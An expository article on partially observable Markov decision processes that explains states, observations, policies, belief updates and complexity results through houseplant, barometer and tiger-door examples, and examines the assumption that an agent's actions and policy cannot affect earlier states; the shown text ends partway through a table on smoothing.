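# Partially observable Markov decision processes and the assumption that actions cannot affect earlier states

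## Agents, hidden states and the order of events

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. An agent is anything that picks actions, such as a person, a firm or a robot. The agent acts, the world changes, the agent gets a partial and perhaps misleading sign of the change, and then the agent acts again. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers worked on it in the decades after. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, connected that work to artificial intelligence. Their examples of such problems include robot navigation, factory process control, oil exploration and transport logistics.

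In the model, an action taken at one step has its consequences at the next, so it can change only what comes later. Several problems in decision theory cast doubt on this assumption, though it seems almost too obvious to count as one and it is hard to see how it could be false for a robot in a corridor. Seeing where the doubt arises requires a little vocabulary.

### A plant and a neighbour

Suppose a neighbour looks after a houseplant for three days while its owner is away. Each morning she looks at the leaves, then either waters the plant or leaves it alone. By the next morning the soil is wetter if she watered it, or a little drier if she didn't.

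The *state* is everything about the world at a given moment that matters for what happens next. Here it is whether the soil around the roots is dry, moist or waterlogged. If old root damage also affected how the plant would do from here on, the state would have to include that damage. The state is hidden because the neighbour cannot see the roots.

She can see only the leaves, and her *observation* is whether they stand up or droop. A plant droops when its soil is too dry or too wet, so the same observation can call for opposite actions.

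Her *history* is the sequence of everything she has observed and done so far. On the second morning it might be "leaves drooping, watered, leaves drooping again". The history helps her distinguish states that look alike. Drooping leaves suggest dry soil after a week without water, but waterlogged soil after heavy watering every day. Kaelbling and colleagues give a similar example, a robot lost in an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and the robot sometimes overshoots its turns. If the robot reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looked the same, which they call "hardly a promising approach".

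The last part of the model is the *reward*, a number that measures how well things are going at each step. Here the reward might be one point for each day the soil is moist, minus a small deduction each time the neighbour waters the plant. She cannot be sure how the soil will respond, so she aims to maximise the expected total over the three days. She need not see the reward, but any sign of it that she does see is another observation.

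She could also push a finger into the soil, which would give her a good deal of information without helping the plant. A POMDP needs no separate category for actions that gather information because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, every action in general both changes the world and yields information. For example, a robot that stops to ask questions loses time, and a robot that drives forward and crashes may learn from the crash that it was in a dead end.

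### Why a policy is more than the actions taken

Before the owner leaves, the neighbour writes down a plan with an entry for each situation she might be in: if the leaves droop on the first morning, water the plant; if they droop again on the second morning and you watered on the first, leave it alone; and so on. This is better than "water every morning", which ignores what she sees. Such a plan is a *policy*, a function that gives the action to take for every possible history, or the probability of each action if the agent chooses randomly. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that a fixed sequence of actions rarely runs as expected in an uncertain world, so they treat a plan as a mapping that covers the agent's behaviour whatever happens.

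Even in this tiny problem the sheet is long. On the first morning there are two possible histories, leaves up or leaves drooping. On the second there are eight, because there are two possible first observations, two first actions and two second observations. On the third there are 32. A complete policy therefore has 42 entries, and the neighbour will use three of them over the three days. There are only eight sequences of actions she could take (two choices on each of three mornings), but she could write 2 to the power of 42, or about 4.4 trillion, different sheets, even without leaving anything to chance.

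So a great many policies lead to the same actions. Some unused entries are for observations that could have occurred but didn't, such as the leaves standing up when in fact they drooped. Others are for histories that can't occur if the neighbour follows the sheet. For example, if the sheet's instruction is to leave the plant alone when the leaves stand up on the first morning, a neighbour who follows it will never face the history "leaves up, watered anyway, leaves drooping", but the sheet still has an entry for it. Of the 42 entries, 28 are of this second kind. Game theorists define a player's strategy in the same way, including moves for positions that a player who follows the strategy never reaches.

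In most problems, an entry that is never used has no effect, but it can have one if the owner reads the sheet before he leaves. Suppose he dislikes the entry for drooping leaves on the third morning and moves the plant to a sunnier window as a precaution. The leaves then stay up and the neighbour never uses that entry, yet it affected where the plant stood from the first day. Nothing travelled back in time, since the sheet already existed when the owner read it. The plant's starting position depended on part of the *policy* but not on any later *action*, so an argument that treats the two as interchangeable will go wrong in a case like this.

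### Reading a barometer and setting one

The word "depend" also has two meanings in ordinary speech: that one thing helps predict another, or that one thing causes another. The standard example of the difference is a barometer. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, note that we can predict the weather, with some probability, from a barometer's reading, but we know that setting the barometer by hand would not change the weather. The reading helps predict the weather because air pressure affects both.

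In an invented example, the air pressure is low on 400 of 1,000 days and high on the other 600. It rains on 80% of the low-pressure days and 10% of the high-pressure days. The barometer reads either "low" or "high", and it is right 90% of the time, whether or not it later rains.

| | Needle at "low" | Needle at "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure (400 days) | 360 days, rain on 288 | 40 days, rain on 32 |
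| High pressure (600 days) | 60 days, rain on 6 | 540 days, rain on 54 |
| All days | 420 days, rain on 294 | 580 days, rain on 86 |

The barometer reads "low" on the 420 days in the first column, and it rains on 294 of them, so the chance of rain given a low reading is 294/420, or 70%. This calculation is an example of *conditioning*, which means keeping only the cases that fit a known fact and seeing how common rain is among them. The probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B.

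Now suppose that someone takes hold of the needle and fixes it at "low" every day, without looking at the sky. All 1,000 days are now days with the needle at "low". The air has not noticed. There are still 400 days of low pressure, with rain on 320, and 600 days of high pressure, with rain on 60. That makes 380 rainy days in 1,000, or 38%, which is the chance of rain for somebody who has no barometer at all. This is *intervening*. A common notation, due to Judea Pearl, marks it with the word "do":

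- P(rain | needle at "low") = 0.70
- P(rain | do(needle at "low")) = 0.38

Observing the needle and setting it by hand also support different conclusions about the pressure. Finding the needle at "low" raises the probability of low pressure from 40% to 86% (360 days out of 420), but moving it there leaves the probability at 40%. The needle's position is evidence about the pressure when the pressure caused it, whereas a position set by hand is evidence only about the needle's effects, which don't include the weather. A person who confused the two might turn the needle to "high" before a picnic, expecting to reduce the risk of rain to 15% (86 days out of 580), but the risk would stay the same.

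The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to explain how to model an intervention. The knob sets the flow of gas, the gas (once lit) sets the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. With the knob on high, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. To intervene on the flame and set it to low, we replace the rule that ties the flame to the gas with "flame = low" and leave every other rule alone. The meat now comes out rare, but the knob still points to high and the gas still flows at full strength. The intervention disconnects the flame from its causes, so the change can affect the meat but not the knob. By contrast, someone who merely sees a low flame on a working grill that nobody has tampered with can conclude that the knob is on low.

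Waldmann and Hagmayer give three conditions for a manipulation to count as an intervention. It must force a value on the variable, overriding the variable's other causes. It must be statistically independent of the causes of the event we want to predict, and it must not affect that event by a separate route. If a man turns a barometer's needle to "low" whenever he sees dark clouds, his action fails the second condition. It doesn't affect the weather, but anyone who sees him do it gets evidence of dark clouds.

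People seem to distinguish seeing from doing fairly well when the causal structure is clear to them. In four experiments by Waldmann and Hagmayer, people learned purely by observation and then made predictions. In one set-up, substance A in animals' blood raises the levels of substances B and C, and C raises the level of substance D. If B is found to be high, D is certain to be high too, because they share a cause. If an inoculation has made B high, D is high only as often as usual, which is half the time. The participants gave different predictions for seeing and for doing, although they had never watched anyone intervene. They had been told the causal structure in advance, so the result does not show that people can work it out unaided.

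Decision theorists care about the difference between observing and intervening because an agent's own action can look like either. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause, while evidential decision theory ranks them by how good an outcome one should expect on learning that one has taken them. The two theories disagree when an action is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of this dispute is misplaced because it depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about. Even so, an agent still has to decide which description fits its own choice.

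### The assumption and its name

The assumption is that what happens up to a given time does not depend on what the agent does afterwards. If the neighbour waters the plant on the third morning, she can change how wet the soil is that night, but not how wet it was on the first day or whether the leaves were already drooping when she came in.

"Depend" here refers to the effect of an intervention. An owner who comes home and finds the watering can in the sink may well infer that the plant's leaves had drooped. He may be right, since drooping leaves prompt his neighbour to water the plant. Her watering is therefore evidence about the plant's earlier state. The assumption allows this and rules out only that her watering could have caused that state.

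In a 2020 essay, Jessica Taylor, who writes on decision theory, used the phrase "linear interactive causality" for the assumption that actions cannot affect earlier states. The essay is about agents that learn their own source code (the text of the program that produces their behaviour), and she thinks the assumption has to be dropped in that case. When a reader asked what the phrase meant, she answered that it was basically the assumption that you are taking part in a POMDP. There is some hidden state, and your actions interact with it in time order, so action 1 affects state 2, but late actions cannot affect early states or observations. The reader asked whether this meant "no backwards causation", and Taylor agreed.

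The same reader pointed out that "linear" would make a person from machine learning think of linear algebra. Taylor was not worried about the confusion, though she was open to a better word. The two senses are unrelated. In her phrase, "linear" means that events lie along a line, earlier ones before later ones, and "interactive" means that agent and world affect each other by turns. The equations inside the model can take any form. For example, twice as much water need not make the soil twice as wet, and past a certain point more water stops helping the plant and starts to drown it. These relationships are non-linear, but they don't change the order of events. Conversely, a model with only linear equations would still break the assumption if today's state depended on tomorrow's action.

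When, then, is it safe to assume that actions cannot affect earlier states and observations, and what fails without that assumption?

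## How a POMDP works, step by step

A POMDP's equations set the order of events, and they are easiest to follow on a small problem. Kaelbling and colleagues used one that is now a standard test case. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. Opening the reward's door gives a reward of +10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side 15% of the time. Once it opens a door, the tiger goes behind one of the two doors at random and the problem starts again.

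### The parts of the model

| Part | Meaning | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | Tiger on the left, tiger on the right |
| A | The possible actions | Listen, open left, open right |
| Ω | The possible observations | Growl from the left, growl from the right |
| T(s, a, s′) | The transition rule: the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | Listening leaves the tiger where it is; opening a door puts it on either side with probability 0.5 |
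| O(s′, a, o) | The observation rule: the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′ | After listening, 0.85 for the tiger's side; after opening a door, 0.5 for each side |
| R(s, a) | The expected reward for action a in state s | −1, 10 or −100 |
| b₀ | The probability of each starting state | 0.5 for each side |
| γ | The discount factor, which shrinks later rewards | 1 if the number of steps is fixed, less than 1 if there is no last step |

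The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. This is the Markov property, the "M" in POMDP, so the plant's present state must include any old root damage that still matters.

A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, 10 points that are ten steps away are worth about 3.5 points now. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the expected total is the same as if rewards were not discounted but the process had a 1 − γ chance of stopping after each step. Problems with a fixed last step (a *finite horizon*) don't need discounting.

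Definitions differ slightly between authors. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) let the agent observe something before its first action, as the neighbour does when she looks at the leaves. Some authors put the observation before the change of state and others put it after, but in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Monahan (1982) considers the two arrangements equivalent. An observation could also depend on the previous state, but Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a modeller can get the same effect with a larger set of states.

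### The probability of a run

A *run* is a full record of what happened, including the states that the agent never saw. Its probability is a product with one factor for each event, in the order in which the events occur:

P(run) = b₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | h₀) × T(s₀, a₀, s₁) × O(s₁, a₀, o₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × T(s₁, a₁, s₂) × O(s₂, a₁, o₂) × …

- b₀(s₀) is the probability that the world starts in state s₀.
- π(a₀ | h₀) is the probability that the policy π gives to action a₀ after history h₀, which is empty at the start. The state does not appear in this factor because the agent can't see it.
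- T(s₀, a₀, s₁) is the probability that this action moves the world from s₀ to s₁.
- O(s₁, a₀, o₁) is the probability of the observation that follows.

The same three factors then repeat for every later step, with a longer history each time.

Suppose the agent plans to listen twice and to open the right-hand door if both growls come from the left. In the run where the tiger is on the left and both growls are correct, the policy and transition factors all equal 1, because the policy is deterministic and listening doesn't move the tiger. The probability of this run is therefore 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.36. The run where the tiger is on the right and both growls are wrong has probability 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.01.

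Each factor gives the probability of one event given only earlier events, so no factor for a state or an observation contains a later action. A computer can therefore simulate a run in order (starting state, action, next state, observation, next action).

### Updating a belief

The agent knows the model and its own history, so it can work out how probable each state is now. This probability distribution is its *belief state*, written b. The agent can compute the new belief, b′, from the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation, without going back over the whole history.

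Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

P(s′ | o, a, b) = P(o | s′, a) × P(s′ | a, b) / P(o | a, b).

The observation rule supplies the first term on the right. The second is the probability of arriving in s′, which the agent gets by adding up all the ways of arriving there:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

To update its belief, the agent predicts how likely each state is after the action, multiplies each probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula includes the action but not the policy used to choose it, because the policy depends only on the history, which the agent already knows.

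Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. Square 3 is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. If the agent walks into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is. At first the agent is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
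|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Predict | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Weigh | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Divide by the total, 0.667 | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The agent can be in square 1 after this move only if the move failed, either from square 1 or from square 2. Each case has probability 0.333 × 0.1. If the agent moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, its belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. It is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, although both observations were the same.

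### When to open a door

An agent that has not listened would choose the wrong door half the time, so opening one is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. Suppose it listens and hears a growl from the left. The tiger hasn't moved, so the prediction leaves the belief alone. Weighing gives 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for the left and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for the right, and dividing by their sum gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is now worth

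0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5.

So the agent is probably right about where the tiger is, but opening a door now would still lose on average. Suppose a second growl comes from the left. Two growls from the left have probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 if it is on the right. The belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of about 6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two growls cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5.

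When only one step is left, the agent should open a door if that is worth more than the −1 it gets for listening. If it believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100, which exceeds −1 when p is above 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues find the same threshold, and argue that an agent cannot in general track only the most likely state, because it has to take its own uncertainty into account. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that remembered only "probably on the left" would open the right-hand door after one growl.

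With two steps left, the agent does at least as well to listen first and choose a door, if any, on the last step as to open a door immediately, however sure it is. Opening a door moves the tiger, so the agent would have one step left and no idea where the tiger was. With discounting and no limit on the number of steps, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best plan is to keep listening until one side has produced two more growls than the other. If listening were right only 65% of the time, the agent would have to wait for a lead of five.

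### Why the belief state is enough

Suppose one agent has heard a growl from the left and then one from the right, and another has heard nothing yet. Their histories differ, but both have a belief of 0.5. Any plan they follow from here has the same expected reward for both, because the past affects future states, observations and rewards only through the present state, and both agents have the same information about that state. Statisticians call a summary like the belief a *sufficient statistic*. A policy that uses only the belief can therefore do as well as any policy that uses the full history.

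This lets the agent treat its problem as one in which it can see the state, because the state is now its belief, which it always knows. From a belief of 0.85, listening leads to 0.97 with probability 0.745 (the next growl agrees) and to 0.5 with probability 0.255 (it disagrees). The reward for an action is its average over the states, weighted by the belief, ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks odd, as if the agent earned rewards merely for believing that it was in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are the true ones and the average is the reward the agent should expect. If the model is wrong, the average may differ from the true expected reward.

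The best plan then follows by working backwards from the last step. Let Vₜ(b) be the most that an agent with belief b can expect to earn in t steps. Then

Vₜ(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | a, b) Vₜ₋₁(b′) ],

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. In the tiger problem without discounting, V₁ is about 6.7 at a belief of 0.97, and −1 at both 0.85 and 0.5. With two steps left and a belief of 0.85, listening is worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 + 0.255 × (−1), or 3.72. An agent that starts with no information and has three steps can therefore expect 3.72 − 1 = 2.72. With only two steps it can expect −2, because a single growl is never enough to justify opening a door.

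Monahan traces the history of these ideas. Shiryaev and Dynkin first studied the control of random processes with incomplete information, and Drake built the first explicit POMDP. Striebel proved that the belief state suffices in a wide class of control problems. At about the same time, Aoki and Åström (*Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, 1965) independently formulated finite-horizon POMDPs as problems in control theory.

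### The shape of the value function

If we treat beliefs as states, no table can list the best action for each one, because even with two doors a belief can be any number between 0 and 1. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) got around this by showing that the value function is *piecewise linear and convex* when the number of remaining steps is finite. This means it consists of finitely many flat pieces and bulges downwards.

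To see why, we can write a plan for the remaining steps as a *policy tree*. The first action is at the top, and below it a branch for each observation leads to the next action. The tree is like the neighbour's sheet without the entries she could never reach by following it. Starting from state s, a tree p has expected value V_p(s). The agent doesn't know the state, so the tree's value to it is the average over its belief, Σₛ b(s) V_p(s). The numbers V_p(s) don't change with the belief, so a graph of the tree's value against the belief is a straight line.

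In the tiger problem with one step left there are three trees, each a single action. Here p is again the probability that the tiger is on the left:

- Listening is worth −1.
- Opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100.
- Opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110p.

The agent picks the action whose line is highest at its current belief, so the value function follows the highest of the three lines. It falls from 10 at p = 0 to −1 at p = 0.1, stays flat until p = 0.9 and climbs back to 10 at p = 1. The function is convex because the maximum of any set of straight lines is convex. With more than two states, the lines become planes or hyperplanes, but the same argument applies.

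The convex shape also means that an agent does better when it knows more. With one step left and no idea where the tiger is, the agent can expect −1. If somebody reliable told it where the tiger was, it could expect 10, so the information is worth 11 points.

The number of trees grows very quickly. The tiger problem has three trees for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most of them are never the best at any belief. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of the two-step trees are best at some belief, and their algorithm avoids building most of the useless ones. If there is no last step, the discounted value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces.

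### How hard it is to find the best policy

A computer can carry out this method, but doing so can take an enormous amount of time. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) describe two obstacles in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. The first is the *curse of history*, which means that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. The second is the *curse of dimensionality*, which arises when a grid of beliefs replaces the histories, because a fine enough grid also has exponentially many points. In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

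Complexity theorists sort problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A computer can solve problems in P in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that finding the best policy is P-complete when the agent can see the state, and that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete when it can't. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems take more than polynomial time, but they are even less likely to have a fast solution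 than NP-complete ones.

Those are worst cases, and recent work looks for easier kinds of POMDP. Bovy and colleagues compare several, asking for each whether some policy can earn at least a given expected reward over a finite horizon.

| What the agent observes | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The state, every time | In P |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| Sometimes the exact state, otherwise nothing | NP-complete |
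| Sometimes the exact state, otherwise other clues | PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as anything in PSPACE) |

Planning gets harder when the agent receives clues between sightings of the state. Without clues, the agent only needs to remember which state it last saw, when it saw it, and what time it is now, so its policy is short enough for a computer to write down and check. With clues, the plan has to branch on each one, and there is always some chance that the agent never sees the exact state. The agent must plan for that case, which is an ordinary POMDP and just as hard to solve.

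Dobson and colleagues make more progress by seeking only a nearly optimal policy. They assume that the POMDP is *decodable*, meaning that a single observation is enough to guess the state with at least a fixed probability of being right, whatever the state is. The houseplant POMDP is decodable because we can guess that the soil is moist if the leaves stand up, and toss a coin between dry and waterlogged if they droop. This guess is right at least half the time in each of the three states, and the chance that seven such guesses in a row are all wrong is less than 1%.

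If the agent knew which recent guess was right, it could work out its belief from there and forget everything earlier. Since it doesn't know, the algorithm keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess, which summarizes the history briefly enough for planning. The running time is *quasipolynomial*, roughly K to the power log K for a problem of size K, where the obvious methods take exponential time. Ignoring constants, that is about 10³⁰ steps instead of 10³⁰¹ when K is 1,000, a large improvement that still doesn't guarantee a fast program. There is probably little room to do better. Golowich and colleagues proved in 2022, under a common conjecture about how hard logic problems are, that no algorithm can be substantially faster on a narrower class of POMDPs, and Dobson and colleagues show that every POMDP in that class is decodable.

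Bovy and colleagues note that the discounted infinite-horizon problem, which has no last step, is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. But a program can still approximate the best possible value as closely as one likes. In the tiger problem with γ = 0.9, everything after the first 100 steps changes the total by less than 0.03. This is enough to determine whether a policy can reach a given target value, except when the best possible value exactly equals the target.

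Without discounting, approximation can also fail. Suppose an agent only has to reach some goal eventually, and we want to find the highest probability of success that any policy can give it. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall a proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can approximate this probability for all POMDPs, even to within one third. A reward in the distant future counts in full, so there is no point after which a program can stop looking ahead.

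Fijalkow and colleagues show that the probability can be approximated to any precision if the present state, the action and the next observation always determine the next state. An agent in such a world may not know the state at first, but once it does, it never loses track of it. The tiger problem belongs to this class if the game ends when a door opens, since the tiger stays put while the agent listens. Another restriction gives "revealing" POMDPs, in which the agent learns the exact state from time to time. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximating the best long-run average reward for these is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. An algorithm therefore exists, but none can be fast in every case. Unlike the conclusion for PSPACE, this one does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

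## What the assumption says, and what it does not say

In the formula for the probability of a run, the factors for states and observations don't depend on later actions or on the policy. So what the agent does tomorrow can't change what happens today, and neither can what it *would* do, tomorrow or in some other situation. An environment can depend on the policy without depending on later actions, so the assumption has a weaker form about actions and a stronger form about policies.

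### The action form

In its action form, the assumption is that forcing the agent to take some action after time t does not change the probability of any state or observation up to t. In the tiger problem, for example, the first growl comes from the left half the time, whether the agent then listens again or opens a door.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built this condition into his account of AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. He calls an environment *chronological* if what the agent perceives at each step, including its reward, depends only on the actions and perceptions up to then. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write this as an equation. With action a₀ just before observation o₁, it is

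ν(o₁ … oₜ ‖ a₀ a₁ a₂ …) = ν(o₁ … oₜ ‖ a′₀ a′₁ a′₂ …) whenever the first t actions are the same in both lists.

Here ν stands for the environment, which takes a list of actions and returns a probability for each list of observations.

The double bar works like "do", although it looks like the single bar of conditional probability. Leike and Hutter point out that ν is not a joint distribution over actions and observations. It takes the actions as given from outside and assigns them no probability. The action form therefore still allows the neighbour's watering to be evidence that the leaves had drooped, which the statistician Leonard Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts rules out.

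Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, check the condition one step at a time:

Σ ν(o₁ … oₙ ‖ a₀ … aₙ₋₁) = ν(o₁ … oₙ₋₁ ‖ a₀ … aₙ₋₂), where the sum is over all possible values of oₙ.

Summing over the latest observation gives the probability of the earlier ones. The latest action, aₙ₋₁, does not appear on the right side of the equation, so the sum on the left must be the same whichever action is taken. A lamp that lights on Monday exactly when somebody presses a button on Tuesday violates this condition, because the sum for "lamp on" is 1 if the person presses the button and 0 if not.

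If nothing is random, an environment is a function from lists of actions to lists of observations. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) notes that the condition then means that adding actions to the end of the action list only adds observations to the end of the observation list. With two actions, two observations and two steps, 64 of the 256 such functions satisfy the condition.

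Hutter's condition covers only what the agent perceives, while the action form also covers hidden states. This difference is harmless. A hidden variable that records tomorrow's action and affects nothing would violate only the action form, but no agent could detect it, and the modeller can delete it.

### The policy form

Under the policy form of the assumption, differences between two policies have no effect until the agent acts at a history where the policies differ. More exactly, if two policies have the same entry for every history at which the agent acted during a given run up to time t, then that run has the same probability under both. Two policies that agree on all histories at which the agent could act before t therefore give the same distribution of events up to t.

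Suppose a keeper reads the agent's policy before he places the tiger. He checks one entry, the agent's next action if it first opens the left-hand door and then hears a growl from the right. If the entry is "listen", he puts the tiger on the left. Otherwise he tosses a coin. Now take two agents that both start by listening and whose policies differ only in this entry, which is "listen" for the first agent and something else for the second. Neither agent will use the entry, because neither starts by opening a door. But the first growl comes from the left 85% of the time for the first agent and 50% of the time for the second.

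The keeper's environment satisfies the action form because he places the tiger before the first growl, and forcing an agent to do something unusual at the second step cannot change where he put it. The policy form fails because the two agents have made the same choice but face different odds.

The policy form implies the action form, provided that an action has the same effects whether the agent chooses it or is forced to take it. If a later action could change an earlier event, two policies that agreed until that action, one taking it and the other not, would give the event different probabilities, which the policy form rules out.

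An environment can also depend on what the agent would do in a history that never happened, even if it doesn't depend on what the agent would do later. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that, after each action, simulates the agent on a copy of its history with all the rewards set to zero. The agent gets +1 if the simulation picks the same action and −1 if it doesn't, so it does best by ignoring its rewards. The simulated history is exactly as long as the real one, so two policies that agree on all histories up to that length earn the same rewards. The environment still breaks the policy form, because the simulated history differs from the real one once the agent has earned a reward.

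Hutter's model of an agent and its environment satisfies both forms. He models each as a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, and the environment writes its responses on another. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it, which guarantees the action form. Each machine also has a private work tape for what Hutter calls its "secrets", so the environment responds to the agent's actions without access to the program that produced them. This guarantees the policy form. Even if the environment happened to contain a copy of the agent's program, replacing the agent would not change that copy.

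Jessica Taylor's phrase "linear interactive causality" covers both forms. Her essay *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* explains it as the intuition that what you see up to a given time depends only on your actions before then. The word "only" excludes both your later actions and the rest of your policy.

### Why the Markov property costs nothing

Any environment with a fixed rule for the next observation, given the history and the action, is a POMDP whose hidden state is the history. The Markov property can therefore hold even for a real plant that responds to a month of past treatment.

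Write the rule as P(o | h, a), the probability of observation o after history h and action a. It can be as complicated as we like. We then build a POMDP as follows:

- The states are the possible histories, and the starting state is the empty history.
- T(h, a, h′) is P(o | h, a) if h′ consists of h followed by a and o, and 0 otherwise.
- O(h′, a, o) is 1 if o is the last observation in h′, and 0 otherwise.
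- R(h, a) is the expected reward for action a after history h.

The next state now depends only on the present state and the action, so the Markov property holds. In the formula for the probability of a run, each step contributes π(a | h) × P(o | h, a) × 1. Multiplying over all the steps gives the product that *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) uses for environments with no Markov assumption. So under any policy, every history has the same probability in the POMDP as in the original environment.

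Every chronological environment has such a rule. Veness and colleagues obtain it by dividing the probability of the first n observations by the probability of the first n − 1. The chronological condition makes the numerators add up to the denominator, so for each history and action, the ratios add up to 1 over the possible next observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the same equivalence for a broader class in which probabilities may add up to less than 1.

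The "hidden" state in this construction is the agent's own history, which an agent with perfect memory always knows. The model no longer includes whether the soil is wet or dry, and the rule averages over the two cases. Hutter uses complete histories as states for this reason, and notes that his model then assumes neither the Markov property nor that the agent can see everything.

If the state is the whole history, two actions and two observations give about 1.1 trillion possible states after 20 steps, and no state ever occurs twice. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2006) constructs an environment that no POMDP with finitely many states can model. A simpler example is a lift in an endlessly tall building with a light only on the ground floor. Predicting when the light will come on requires a state that includes the floor, and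 there are infinitely many floors.

An agent also can't learn the rule by counting how often each observation follows a given history, because it never sees the same history twice. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls an agent that treats every history as unique "more of a theoretical artifact than a realizable algorithm". The construction shows that a POMDP exists, but solving one requires a smaller set of states.

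### Langford's remark about physics

The machine-learning researcher John Langford has remarked that a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the state, is an assumption but a POMDP is not, "up to newtonian physics". He is right about the Markov property, and the history construction proves this point without any physics.

Physics suggests a more compact state. In Newtonian mechanics, the positions and velocities of all particles, together with any outside forces, determine what happens next. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, describes classical physics as approximately "2nd-order Markov", meaning that the last two snapshots are enough to predict what follows. One photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show which way it is moving, but comparing it with a second taken a moment later does.

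The remark is less convincing as a defence of the policy form. The history construction needs a fixed rule that contains no later actions and stays the same whatever the policy. Newtonian physics lets us calculate forwards from a starting state, but the environment can still depend on the policy, because a real agent is made of particles too. The neighbour's sheet is ink on paper, and the owner can read it. Including the sheet in the state would make the whole world Markov again, but the sheet would then be both the policy and part of the starting state, so we could no longer change the policy while holding the starting state fixed. A POMDP must allow such changes, because its starting distribution b₀ is the same for every policy.

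The model's substantive assumptions are that actions cannot affect earlier states and that the environment depends on the agent's policy only through the actions the agent takes. Hutter wrote that most environments, if not all, fit his description, which seems too strong if some environments depend directly on the policy. *AIXIjs* (2017) treats environments in general as POMDPs but stipulates the chronological property separately. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this independence from the policy as a standard assumption of reinforcement learning.

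### Cases that only look like exceptions

Later observations often change what we believe about an earlier state. Revising that belief is called *smoothing*. In the four-square corridor, the agent moved east twice without seeing the goal. After the first move, it gave a probability of 45% to being in square 2. But a move east from square 2 reaches the goal 90% of the time, so the second failure suggests that the agent was somewhere else after the first move.

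| Where the agent was after its first move | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the time | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
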